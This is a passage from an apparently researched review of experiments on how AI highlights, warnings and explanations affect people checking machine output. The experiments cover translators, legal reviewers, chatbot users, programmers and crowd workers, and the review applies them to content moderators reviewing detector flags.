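| False marks changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| False marks kept as they were | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected the translators to keep almost none of the false marks. Most translators rejected nearly all of them, and the median translator kept 8.8% in the first language pair and 13.5% in the second. The averages were higher because a few translators kept many more, including one who kept 78.8%. If moderators differ this much, how well an innocent user is protected from a wrong flag could depend heavily on who reviews the case.

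Moderators might accept more false marks than the reviewers did, because a detector's typical mistakes, such as marking a swear word in a harmless complaint, are harder to reject than random words. But they might also accept fewer, because a moderator usually has to enter a decision either way, whereas the reviewers could keep a mark by doing nothing.

The translators also kept searching the unmarked text. When an AI system supplied the marks, the translators kept just under half of them unchanged and added about 1.7 new marks for every AI mark in one language pair and 2.0 in the other. Starting from AI marks improved their work, as measured by agreement with reviews in which people had checked human marks. But it saved only 12% of the time in one language pair and 2% in the other, presumably because the translators still read everything.

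Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, also tested whether professionals notice what the AI misses. They inserted obvious nonsense into some translations, such as "squirrels are never" at the end of a sentence about a meeting, and left it unmarked. These professionals didn't neglect unmarked text. Translators with AI marks elsewhere in the text marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without AI marks.

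Translators who saw AI marks were better at marking the added nonsense, but they took it into account less consistently in their overall ratings. Each translator also scored the same translation without the nonsense. Translators without AI marks gave the damaged version the lower score 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those with AI marks.

The AI marks also lowered the average rating from 81.8 to 76.7 out of 100. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks may have focused attention on faults. The lower scores could be more accurate, or the marks could have made the translations look worse than they were.

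The professionals accepted fewer of the AI's marks after it made a visible mistake. They accepted 84% in the document just before one with planted nonsense, and 73% in the document just after it. This caution would help a moderator if the next flag were also wrong, but it could lead them to dismiss a correct one, because one obvious mistake is weak evidence that the next flag is wrong.

### Law students and legal editors

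The main experiment on legal review, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), tested 206 students from nine US law schools. They read three legal complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, answered factual questions about each, and judged whether the plaintiff should win. Some saw blue highlights, some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw both, and the rest had no help.

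The highlights came from a model that writes summaries, with darker shades on the words that most influenced its summary. Students with only highlights finished in 941 seconds on average, about 30% less time than the 1,338 seconds students took without help. Summaries alone saved no time. Students who had both were slower than those with only highlights, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Students in all four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. The highlights also didn't shift their opinions about who should win or lead them to write shorter explanations. But the test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences larger than about seven percentage points, so the highlights might still have reduced accuracy by a smaller amount.

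The task also suited highlights better than most moderation does. The answers were in the text, so students could confirm them once they found the right passage. The researchers also used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged good enough to publish, which were 58 of the 100 available. The experiment therefore shows how highlights perform when the AI is working well, but it didn't test wrong flags. Nielsen and colleagues add that other studies have found differences between the decisions of law students and judges, although looking up facts may depend less on professional experience.

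It isn't clear why the students were faster. They did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki et al., 2023) used scrolling records from the same experiment and found that highlights didn't change the share of time that students spent on each part of a complaint. Scrolling records show only which part of the document was on the screen, not which words people looked at, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the eye-tracking evidence that highlights attract attention. The analysis compared students who had a summary with students who had a summary and highlights, so it left out the group with the largest time saving.

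The same paper mentions an experiment by Branting and colleagues in which highlights from a model that classified legal cases didn't demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of decisions. Highlights may therefore help people look up facts without helping them reach a verdict.

The evidence on experienced legal reviewers comes from two editors at the information company Thomson Reuters, who had both used its editing tool for more than ten years. In *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021), they checked AI summaries against the original court cases. Each editor checked 11 cases with the shaded highlights later shown to the students, and 11 without. The median time was 148 seconds without highlights and 83 seconds with them, a 44% reduction.

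The researchers also tested highlights that marked only the sentences closest in wording to the summary. These saved almost no time, with a median of 118 seconds compared with 120 without highlights. The shaded highlights may have helped more because they also marked details missing from the summary, which let the editors check whether it was complete. One summary described an insurance dispute as a car accident, and an editor used the shaded highlights to find and correct the mistake.

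However, the times varied a lot for reasons unrelated to highlights. In the first round, one editor's median time was 73 seconds with shaded highlights and 132 without. Three weeks later, the same editor's median was 72 seconds on different cases without highlights. Practice or easier cases can evidently make as much difference as the highlights did. Norkute and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of the finished summaries, so the editors may have saved time by checking less carefully.

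### What professionals prefer and what helps them

Of the 25 Snapchat moderators, 21 (84%) liked the version with labelled spans best. Only nine had become measurably faster with the spans, and the group hadn't become more accurate. In the survey, 60% said they had used the spans consistently, compared with 8% for the general policy text, which most looked at only when in doubt. Some complained about wrong spans, and some said they still had to read the whole post for context. Moderators may have preferred the spans because they made the task more pleasant, which would be a benefit in a tiring job but not the same as better decisions.

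The translators in QE4PE had the opposite reaction. Most said the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one described them as "more of an eye distraction". Yet the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, and the comparison with unaided translators suggests the highlights did influence their edits.

The translators' view is understandable. There were only 13 planted errors in more than 300 passages, so most of the highlights they saw didn't mark a serious mistake. They could see which highlights were unnecessary, but not which errors they would have missed without help. They may also have been right about the overall benefit, given how many major errors remained. Few of them were impressed even by the highlights based on other professionals' corrections, so greater accuracy alone might not make such tools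 popular.

Both legal editors said they preferred highlights that matched the summary's wording to no highlights, although these had saved no time. They strongly preferred the shaded highlights, partly because shading throughout the text gave them the impression that the software had examined the whole case. One editor saw no highlighted injuries in a case and felt confident there were none, because otherwise "they'd been caught by light blue".

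That confidence was sometimes misplaced. The court documents could be up to 100 pages long, but the software processed only the first 4,800 words of a case, so nothing after that point could turn blue, however important it was. A review tool could prevent this mistake by greying out any text the detector hasn't processed, so that moderators don't take a lack of colour as a sign that the text is harmless.

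## Experiments on checking the output of language models

People who use chatbots often have to decide whether an answer is right, much as moderators have to decide whether a flag is right. Researchers have tried to help chatbot users with two kinds of highlight. One marks words that the model may have got wrong, and people who go along with it become more wary of the model. The other marks the facts that an answer is based on, and people who go along with it become more willing to accept the answer.

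A moderator's job is to check the detector, and a suspicion highlight marks the detector's evidence, so it supports the flag even though it casts doubt on the user. The same applies when the flagged text is a chatbot's answer. A date highlighted in red casts doubt on the chatbot but supports the detector's decision that the answer contains an error. Experiments on marks of support are therefore probably a better guide to what happens in a review queue than experiments on marks of doubt, though the latter still show what makes people check.

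### Red numbers in search results

People rarely check a chatbot's answer unless they have a reason to. In the first experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 online workers chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine and took 3.4 minutes per decision, while others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 and took 1.6 minutes. On four easy pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

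The fifth pair included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 often got wrong, because it mixed up the figures for the rear seats up and folded. For this pair, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the tool. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the tool asked again about one of the cars or measurements. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

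The second experiment gave 120 people three pairs of cars and a tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. The model gave reliable answers about the first two pairs, but its first answer about the third pair usually contained a mistake.

| What people saw | Correct choices on the third pair | Average number of questions to the tool |
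|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 2.2 |
| Unlikely numbers in red | 53% | 3.0 |
| Unlikely numbers in red, likely ones in green | 58% | 3.6 |

Each group had about 40 people, so the difference between the two coloured versions amounts to roughly two people. The difference between colour and plain text is much larger.

A red number doesn't show which car is better, so people could improve only by looking further. Many began by asking the tool to compare both cars in a single question. In the plain-text group, 19 people did this, and only two of them asked a useful follow-up question on the second or third pair. All 19 chose correctly on the second pair and wrongly on the third. In the coloured groups, 5 of the 24 people who began this way followed up on the second pair, where the tool's answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was usually wrong. The red numbers therefore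 led people to check mostly when there was an error to find, though about half still didn't check on the third pair. Those who checked took longer to decide.

The researchers set up the third pair so that checking would work. They secretly gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one about that pair. The model therefore tended to assign a low probability to its wrong number and to give the right one when asked again. Outside the experiment, a model may repeat its mistake when asked again.

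The model may also assign a high probability to a wrong number, which would then stay uncoloured or even turn green. The confusion about the rear seats could have been such an error, since both figures were real measurements of the car, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no access to GPT-3.5's probabilities. The experiment didn't test how people treat a wrong number that isn't red.

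Better detectors still leave some errors unmarked. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector made by prompting a language model marked at least part of 75% of the passages that people had labelled as errors (7,542 of 10,066). GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the missed passages to mistakes by the human labellers. If GPT-5.4 was right, the detector missed about 900 real errors, or roughly one in ten. Most of these were overgeneralisations or unsupported details, which readers could easily overlook as well.

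### Doubts that people can't settle

Colour helped people much less when they had no way to look for more information. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. They could not ask the model follow-up questions. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and showed each about equally often.

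One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice with uncertain words in strong red if their probability was below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. A third saw plain advice that ended with a sentence reminding them to verify it. The table covers the cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Its last two columns use the formulas for sensitivity and criterion, with good advice as the signal.

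| What people saw | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Colour reduced the share of bad advice that people followed by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. It also reduced the share of good advice they followed by 14 points, though this drop could be due to chance. Most of the change was in people's criterion for accepting advice. They became more sceptical of everything the model told them but hardly better at telling good advice from bad, and their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw plain advice.

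People with coloured advice gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a correct one. They also rated their advice as less accurate and less helpful than people with plain advice did.

The reminder worked better, although it was the same sentence every time and didn't indicate where the mistake might be. It didn't significantly improve people's choices about when to follow advice in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, whereas a moderator might see the same reminder hundreds of times a day.

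The contrast with the car experiment fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. When a cargo figure was marked in red, people knew exactly what to look up and could do so in seconds, whereas a red word in a logical argument gave them nothing to look up. For moderators, the equivalent of asking again is reading the rest of the conversation, so a highlight can prompt a useful check only if the tool lets them see the rest.

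### Choosing which words to doubt

The colours in both experiments came from the model's own probabilities. This method is older than today's chatbots. In 2019, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush released GLTR, a tool for spotting machine-written text. It coloured each word by its rank among a language model's predictions, with green for the ten most likely words and yellow, red and purple for less likely ones. Machine-written text of the time was mostly green, because the models usually chose likely words. People recognised it 72% of the time with the colours and 54% without them.

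That result dates from the time of GPT-2, whose writing was much easier to tell from a person's. It doesn't show how well people would do with text from current models, or with text that a person and a model wrote together. The task also suited the method unusually well, because predictable wording was direct evidence that a machine had written the text. Predictable wording is much weaker evidence that a statement is true or that a line of code is correct.

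In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlights in programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each repaired three short programs, with ten minutes for each and a different version of the tool each time. One version had no highlights, and another highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694.

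The remaining version highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, with six working on each program, and highlighted everything that at least four of the six edited. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text, about 200 characters across the three programs.

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens highlighted | Likely edits highlighted |
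|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed by the finished program | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers edited | | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens that programmers edited | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when unlikely tokens were. The differences in tests passed were large but not statistically significant with only 30 people. Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit over leaving the code unhighlighted.

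Codex often assigned low probabilities where several choices would have worked, such as the name of a new variable or the start of a function, so those places were highlighted in red although nothing was wrong with them. One Python program used "end" as a command, which doesn't exist in Python. Codex gave this mistake a high enough probability that it wasn't highlighted, but highlights based on edits marked it.

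Because those highlights were learned from people's corrections, they leave out what people tend to overlook. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, and the only highlight was on a "0" that it wrongly added to every result. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass all the researchers' tests, but the program would still have failed in one case that neither the tests nor the highlights covered. A moderation tool trained on passages that moderators had marked would probably miss the same things those moderators missed.

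The experiment also tested these highlights under ideal conditions, because the researchers based them on edits they had already collected for the same programs. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. The table also doesn't show whether the highlights drew attention away from other errors. Programmers edited 13% of the unmarked tokens when likely edits were highlighted, compared with 21% of all tokens when nothing was highlighted. But that 21% includes the tokens that most needed editing, so it would be higher even if highlights didn't change how people read the rest.

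### Highlighted facts that support an answer

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that mark the facts supporting an answer. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, and a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model repeats the question with the key facts highlighted, then highlights the same facts wherever its reasoning uses them. A reader can trace each highlighted fact in the answer back to the question.

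The researchers collected 120 answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short passages. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. They made a copy of each answer with the highlights removed, so the wording was the same in both versions. Sixty-three students judged ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. Each student saw only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

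| | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 62.4 | 78.8% | 72.2% | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| Highlighted answers | 47.3 | 84.5% | 54.8% | 1.14 | −0.45 |

Students saved 15 seconds per answer, or about a quarter of their time. They accepted more of the right answers but many more of the wrong ones. The last two columns, calculated from the average scores, show a clear shift towards accepting answers and somewhat poorer judgement. A company should worry about this pattern in a review queue, where accepting the machine's answer means upholding the flag.

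Whether highlights raise or lower overall accuracy depends on *p*, the share of answers that are right. They gain 5.66 percentage points on right answers and lose 17.38 on wrong ones, so the two effects cancel out when

5.66 × *p* = 17.38 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 17.38/23.04, or about 75%.

Highlights raise overall accuracy from 78.2% to 81.5% when 90% of answers are right, but lower it from 75.5% to 69.7% when only half are right.

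Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help in practice because language models are usually right. They used the students' scores to estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of test questions. Part of that gain comes from the models themselves, which answered more questions correctly when they had to highlight facts. The same method gives a predicted loss of about two points on a set of questions about where objects are, which the models answered correctly only 47% to 72% of the time.

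Because violations are rare, even a detector that is right about almost all prompts can produce a queue of mostly wrong flags, as in the earlier example where only 150 of 500 flags were right. The argument that models are usually right therefore doesn't carry over to moderation. If moderators' figures were like the students', highlights would reduce accuracy in that queue.

The 75% figure is a rough estimate, because the students' scores varied widely. On wrong answers, the standard deviation was 30 points with highlights and 22 without. Each student saw only about five wrong answers, so one mistake changed a score by around 20 points. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop on wrong answers is 2.6 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. The gain on right answers is less than one standard error, so it may not exist. If it doesn't, highlights would save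 time but reduce accuracy whenever some answers were wrong.

A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. The researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones, even if their judgement was no different.

Some wrong answers that students accepted show how supporting highlights can mislead. One passage described an American football game in which a player kicked field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the final quarter. The model highlighted the first two, missed the third and answered "two". Students who followed the highlights found evidence for both goals and accepted the answer. As in the chilli case, the highlighted words are in the text, but the decisive fact is in a part that the machine missed.

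Another accepted answer was wrong even though its highlights were accurate. The model picked out the correct numbers from an arithmetic problem but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Because the highlights showed the correct numbers, the calculation may have looked more reliable than it was. A detector can likewise highlight a phrase that is really in the text and still misclassify the text because of it.

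### Lower trust and unchanged behaviour

*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) tested written warnings instead of colour. In this pilot study, 18 people took a history quiz with help from a chatbot. A third of the chatbot's answers were correct, a third contained subtle errors and a third contained obvious ones. One group saw no warning, another saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the last saw warnings about the specific problem in each answer.

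| Warning | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct despite subtle errors | Correct despite obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Specific warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Specific warnings gave the best results, but the standard notice accounted for more than half of the improvement, much as the reminder did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. With six people in each group, each percentage is based on only 36 answers, and specific warnings led to just three or four more correct answers than the standard notice in each of the last two columns. The researchers prepared the errors themselves, so the warnings could describe them accurately. The pilot therefore doesn't show how people respond to a wrong warning, which is what a moderator faces when a flag is wrong. Some participants, including one who said "I just want the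 correct answer," also disliked having to work out the solution.

The paper is inconsistent about trust. Its abstract says that specific warnings may reduce trust in the system, but the people who saw them reported more trust than the other groups did.

A larger study found that trust can fall without a visible change in behavior. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to improve two 300-word drafts (approximate length) that a language model had written from papers about missions to Mars. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked. For one draft, they used an ordinary display, where clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the source text. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits each answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers.

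| | Ordinary source highlights | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the model's draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability of the display | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust was significantly lower with PaperTrail, but people left about as much of the draft unchanged. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated display in a session of about 20 minutes may have used up effort people would otherwise have put into editing. If so, moderators under time pressure could also trust a detector less and still uphold its flags.

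However, the study counted edits and didn't measure whether they made the text more accurate. Someone who became suspicious of a sentence, checked it and found it correct would rightly leave it unchanged. Both displays had highlights linked to sources, so the comparison tests the effect of adding detail, not of highlighting itself. With 26 people, a moderate change in editing could have gone unnoticed.

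Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for observing the decisions people make. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a display that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be true, and those who had thought a faulty answer was accurate trusted the model less once the colours exposed its errors. The researchers had written the answer and set the scores by hand, so the colours were more dependable than a real detector's would be. In *HILL* (2024), Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues built a chatbot display that highlights possible falsehoods and tested it with a survey of 17 people and five interviews. These methods can show whether people like such a display but not how often it would mislead them.

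PaperTrail lists the claims in an answer and uses red cards to show relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer. Highlights in flagged text cannot show such missing information. A moderation tool could similarly list earlier messages that might explain a flagged prompt, such as the one about the chilli contest. The NASA study tested all of PaperTrail's features together, so it doesn't show whether this list helped. The software took about 90 seconds to process a new question, five times as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on an entire post.

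## Experiments on other text decisions with fallible advice

Moderators have to work out which machine advice is right and which is wrong. Researchers have studied the same problem with hotel reviews, short biographies, news articles and other texts. In most of these experiments, highlighted words saved time or made people follow the machine more often, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The participants were mostly crowd workers without a written policy. The machine could also recommend either answer, whereas every flag in a review queue recommends the same one.

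### Useful and misleading highlights

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested highlights without a machine's verdict. Crowd workers read summaries of research papers and decided whether each study involved older adults, or whether it involved technology for online social contact. Others read Amazon reviews and decided whether the product was a book.

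The highlights came from earlier workers who had marked the reasons for their answers. Two researchers then judged which marks would help a reader and which were irrelevant or misleading. In the first experiment, with 1,337 workers, some groups saw useful highlights on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the texts, and unhelpful highlights on the rest. Another group saw all the earlier workers' marks combined, with darker colour where more workers agreed, and a control group saw plain text.

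| Question | Median accuracy, plain text | Median accuracy, all highlights useful | Median seconds, plain text | Median seconds, fastest group with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults? | 67% | 78% | 12.8 | 12.4 (combined marks) |
| Social technology? | 67% | 67% | 32.5 | 18.5 (no useful highlights) |
| Book? | 94% | 94% | 15.6 | 9.5 (all useful) |

Accuracy didn't rise significantly even when every highlight was useful. The 11-point gain on the first question could easily be due to chance. Poor highlights did lower accuracy in some cases. On the book question, workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts did significantly worse than every other group.

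On the social technology question, the fastest group was the one whose highlights were all useless. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers noticed this and learned to ignore the highlights. That might explain why they did better than workers with mixed highlights, but not why they were so much faster than workers with plain text. They may have put less effort into the task. A company that tracks review times could therefore see moderators speed up even when the highlights are useless.

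The harm was greatest on texts with misleading highlights. For the social technology question, the F1 score was 0.72 with plain text. On texts with misleading highlights, it was 0.18 in the group where a third of the texts had useful highlights and 0.55 in the group where two-thirds did. These scores cover different sets of texts, and some of the texts with misleading highlights may have been harder anyway, so the highlights may not explain the whole gap.

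The second experiment used long texts, five out of six of which had useful highlights. When workers judged six texts per page, highlights cut the median time per text from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, or 44%. Accuracy was 67% with and without them. But only 23% of the workers assigned to plain text went ahead with the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. The workers who stayed with plain text may have been more conscientious, which could have made them slower and more accurate. The true time saving may therefore be smaller than 44%, and highlights may have improved accuracy even though both groups scored 67%.

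In the third experiment, software chose the highlights. Depending on the program and the question, only 18% to 62% of them were useful, and accuracy didn't improve. One program was a question-answering model that looked for the passage most relevant to the worker's question, and it highlighted something even if a paper had nothing to do with social technology. Tools that colour the highest-scoring words in every flagged text have the same flaw. Current models would probably choose useful passages more often than these 2019 programs, but even a better model can't find evidence of a violation in a harmless text.

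### Heatmaps on hotel reviews

Ramírez's workers saw only highlights, whereas a moderator also knows what the detector decided. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested highlights with and without a classifier's verdict. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that crowd workers had written for an earlier study. People are very bad at this, while a simple classifier got 87% of the 320 test reviews right. In each version of the experiment, 80 people judged 20 reviews each. The heatmap used shades of blue to mark the ten words with the most weight in the classifier.

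| What people saw with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Machine's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap improved accuracy only slightly on its own, but by more than ten percentage points when people also saw the machine's verdict. The larger gain isn't strong evidence for highlights, because the machine was so much more accurate than the people that anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their score.

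We can work out how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. People with the heatmap followed the machine 78.7% of the time and were correct 72.5% of the time. Let *h* be the share of right verdicts that they followed and *f* the share of wrong ones. Then

0.87 × *h* + 0.13 × *f* = 0.787

0.87 × *h* + 0.13 × (1 − *f*) = 0.725.

The solution is *h* = 0.79 and *f* = 0.74, meaning that people followed 79% of the machine's right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. This gives a *d′* of only about 0.2. When the machine was wrong, people were correct about a quarter of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing at random. Lai and Tan also found no statistically significant difference between how often this group followed right and wrong verdicts.

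Lai and Tan tested a placebo heatmap that marked random words. People followed the machine's verdict 73.4% of the time with this heatmap, significantly less than with the real one but significantly more than with the verdict alone. Part of a heatmap's effect on how often people follow the machine may therefore come from the mere presence of colour, though placebo highlights didn't make people more accurate in the experiment by Carvallo and colleagues.

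The task was a hard test for highlights because the clues to a fake review are far from obvious. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in a fake example and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. By contrast, a moderator who sees "destroy him" in red understands at once why the words might matter, and is much better able to disagree.

In the same study, people followed the machine more when the screen gave its accuracy as 50% than when it gave no figure, although a machine that is right half the time is no better than guessing between two answers. Adding that the machine was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed this effect. A company that wants moderators to know how often its flags are right should therefore probably give them a count as well as a percentage.

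### When people and machine are equally good

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used texts on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to avoid the problem of an AI that outperforms people. Crowd workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI classified 84% of them correctly. All workers with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

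On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding highlights produced no measurable improvement. Results were similar for book reviews and for law school admission questions, where the AI's advice came with written arguments instead of highlights.

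For the beer reviews and the law questions, average accuracy didn't change because explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy was still about the same in a version of the review tasks with better explanations, in which a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people with highlights were about five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and participants learned after every review whether their answer had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people noticed the obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less. Moderators may find out about a wrong decision only after an appeal, if at all, so they have less chance to learn this way.

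Bansal and colleagues also tested adding a second highlight colour for words that supported the opposite answer. In one review that the AI wrongly labelled positive, this colour marked the negative ending, which readers might otherwise have missed.

In a pilot with 50 people per version, two-sided highlights led to less overreliance than one-sided ones, but people also gained less when the AI was right. The main experiment found no significant difference in overall accuracy. The researchers then tried showing the second colour only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but again didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. Questioning a wrong recommendation helps only if people also find the right answer themselves.

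A moderation tool could use the second colour for borderline flags, where a moderator most needs to see evidence in the user's favour. This would work only if the software could recognise such evidence.

### When highlights reveal a bad reason

Highlights might be most useful when they show that a detector reacted to the wrong thing, such as "kill" in a question about Python. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested something close to this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 crowd workers to judge from 14 short biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each and was wrong about six. All six errors matched a stereotype, as the AI classified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

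One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights from a model that used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". Both models were simple enough for the highlights to reflect what drove their decisions. The researchers chose biographies on which the two models gave the same answers, so any difference between the second and third groups came from the highlighted words rather than the advice.

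| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 59.5% |
| Job words highlighted | 56.9% |
| Gendered words highlighted | 58.0% |
| Accepting every recommendation | 57.1% |

The differences between the three groups weren't statistically significant. Without highlights, people did only slightly better than they would have by accepting every recommendation, and with highlights this advantage nearly disappeared.

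In Gallaga's article *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants' rejection rate was 4.5 percentage points higher when the highlights showed gendered words. They evidently noticed that the AI had a poor reason for its answer. But they rejected more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones, and the ratio between the two didn't improve.

People's opinions of the AI's fairness had a similar effect. People who rated it least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest. Among people who saw gendered words, the rejection rate rose for both right and wrong recommendations.

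This weakens the case for using highlights to expose a detector's mistakes, because a flag can be right even when the reason for it is bad. Still, the experiment was somewhat unfair to the participants. Schoeffer and colleagues deliberately made the model that relied on irrelevant words as accurate as the one that relied on relevant words. Outside the laboratory, the first model would usually make more mistakes, so it would be sensible to reject more of its advice.

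The highlights also changed whom the errors affected. Without highlights, people mistook professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often when the professor was a woman. Highlighting gendered words cut that gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job words widened it. The gap narrowed because people shifted errors from women to men, not because they got better at finding the AI's mistakes.

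Something similar could happen if a hate speech detector highlighted the name of an ethnic group or a word from a dialect. Moderators might suspect bias and overturn more of these flags. That would protect some innocent users in that group, but it could leave more real abuse in place.

### News articles and journalists

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared highlights with written explanations. In the study, 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists rated how truthful eight news articles were, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's rating. The researchers had set the AI's ratings themselves, including two wrong ones that showed a true article as fake and a fake article as true.

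One group saw only the rating. A second also saw highlights on claims worth checking and on emotional language, and a note on how hard the article was to read. A third got a short written explanation based on work by human fact-checkers.

With the AI, the crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, averaged over the three versions. The journalists were already right 88% of the time and improved only to 89%. On the two articles where the AI's rating was wrong, both groups became less accurate after seeing it, though the journalists followed it much less than the crowd workers did. This fits the results from Snapchat, where experienced moderators seemed able to resist misleading spans.

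The paper concludes that written explanations helped crowd workers perform almost as well as journalists. The evidence for this is thin. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowd workers when both saw highlights, but not when both saw written explanations. Each version had only seven to ten journalists, so the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference with written explanations.

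Both kinds of explanation significantly raised crowd workers' trust in the AI. The paper also attributes blind trust in wrong ratings to the written explanations, but it doesn't break down the results for the two wrongly rated articles by version. We therefore can't tell whether highlights or written explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, or whether either was worse than the rating alone.

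### Conditions that reduce overreliance

The clearest evidence that highlights can protect people from wrong advice comes from a task with mazes rather than text. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

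The first experiment used mazes of three sizes. In the small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. In a small maze, people could find the exit themselves about as easily as they could trace the path. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path led people to accept significantly fewer wrong suggestions and made them more accurate.

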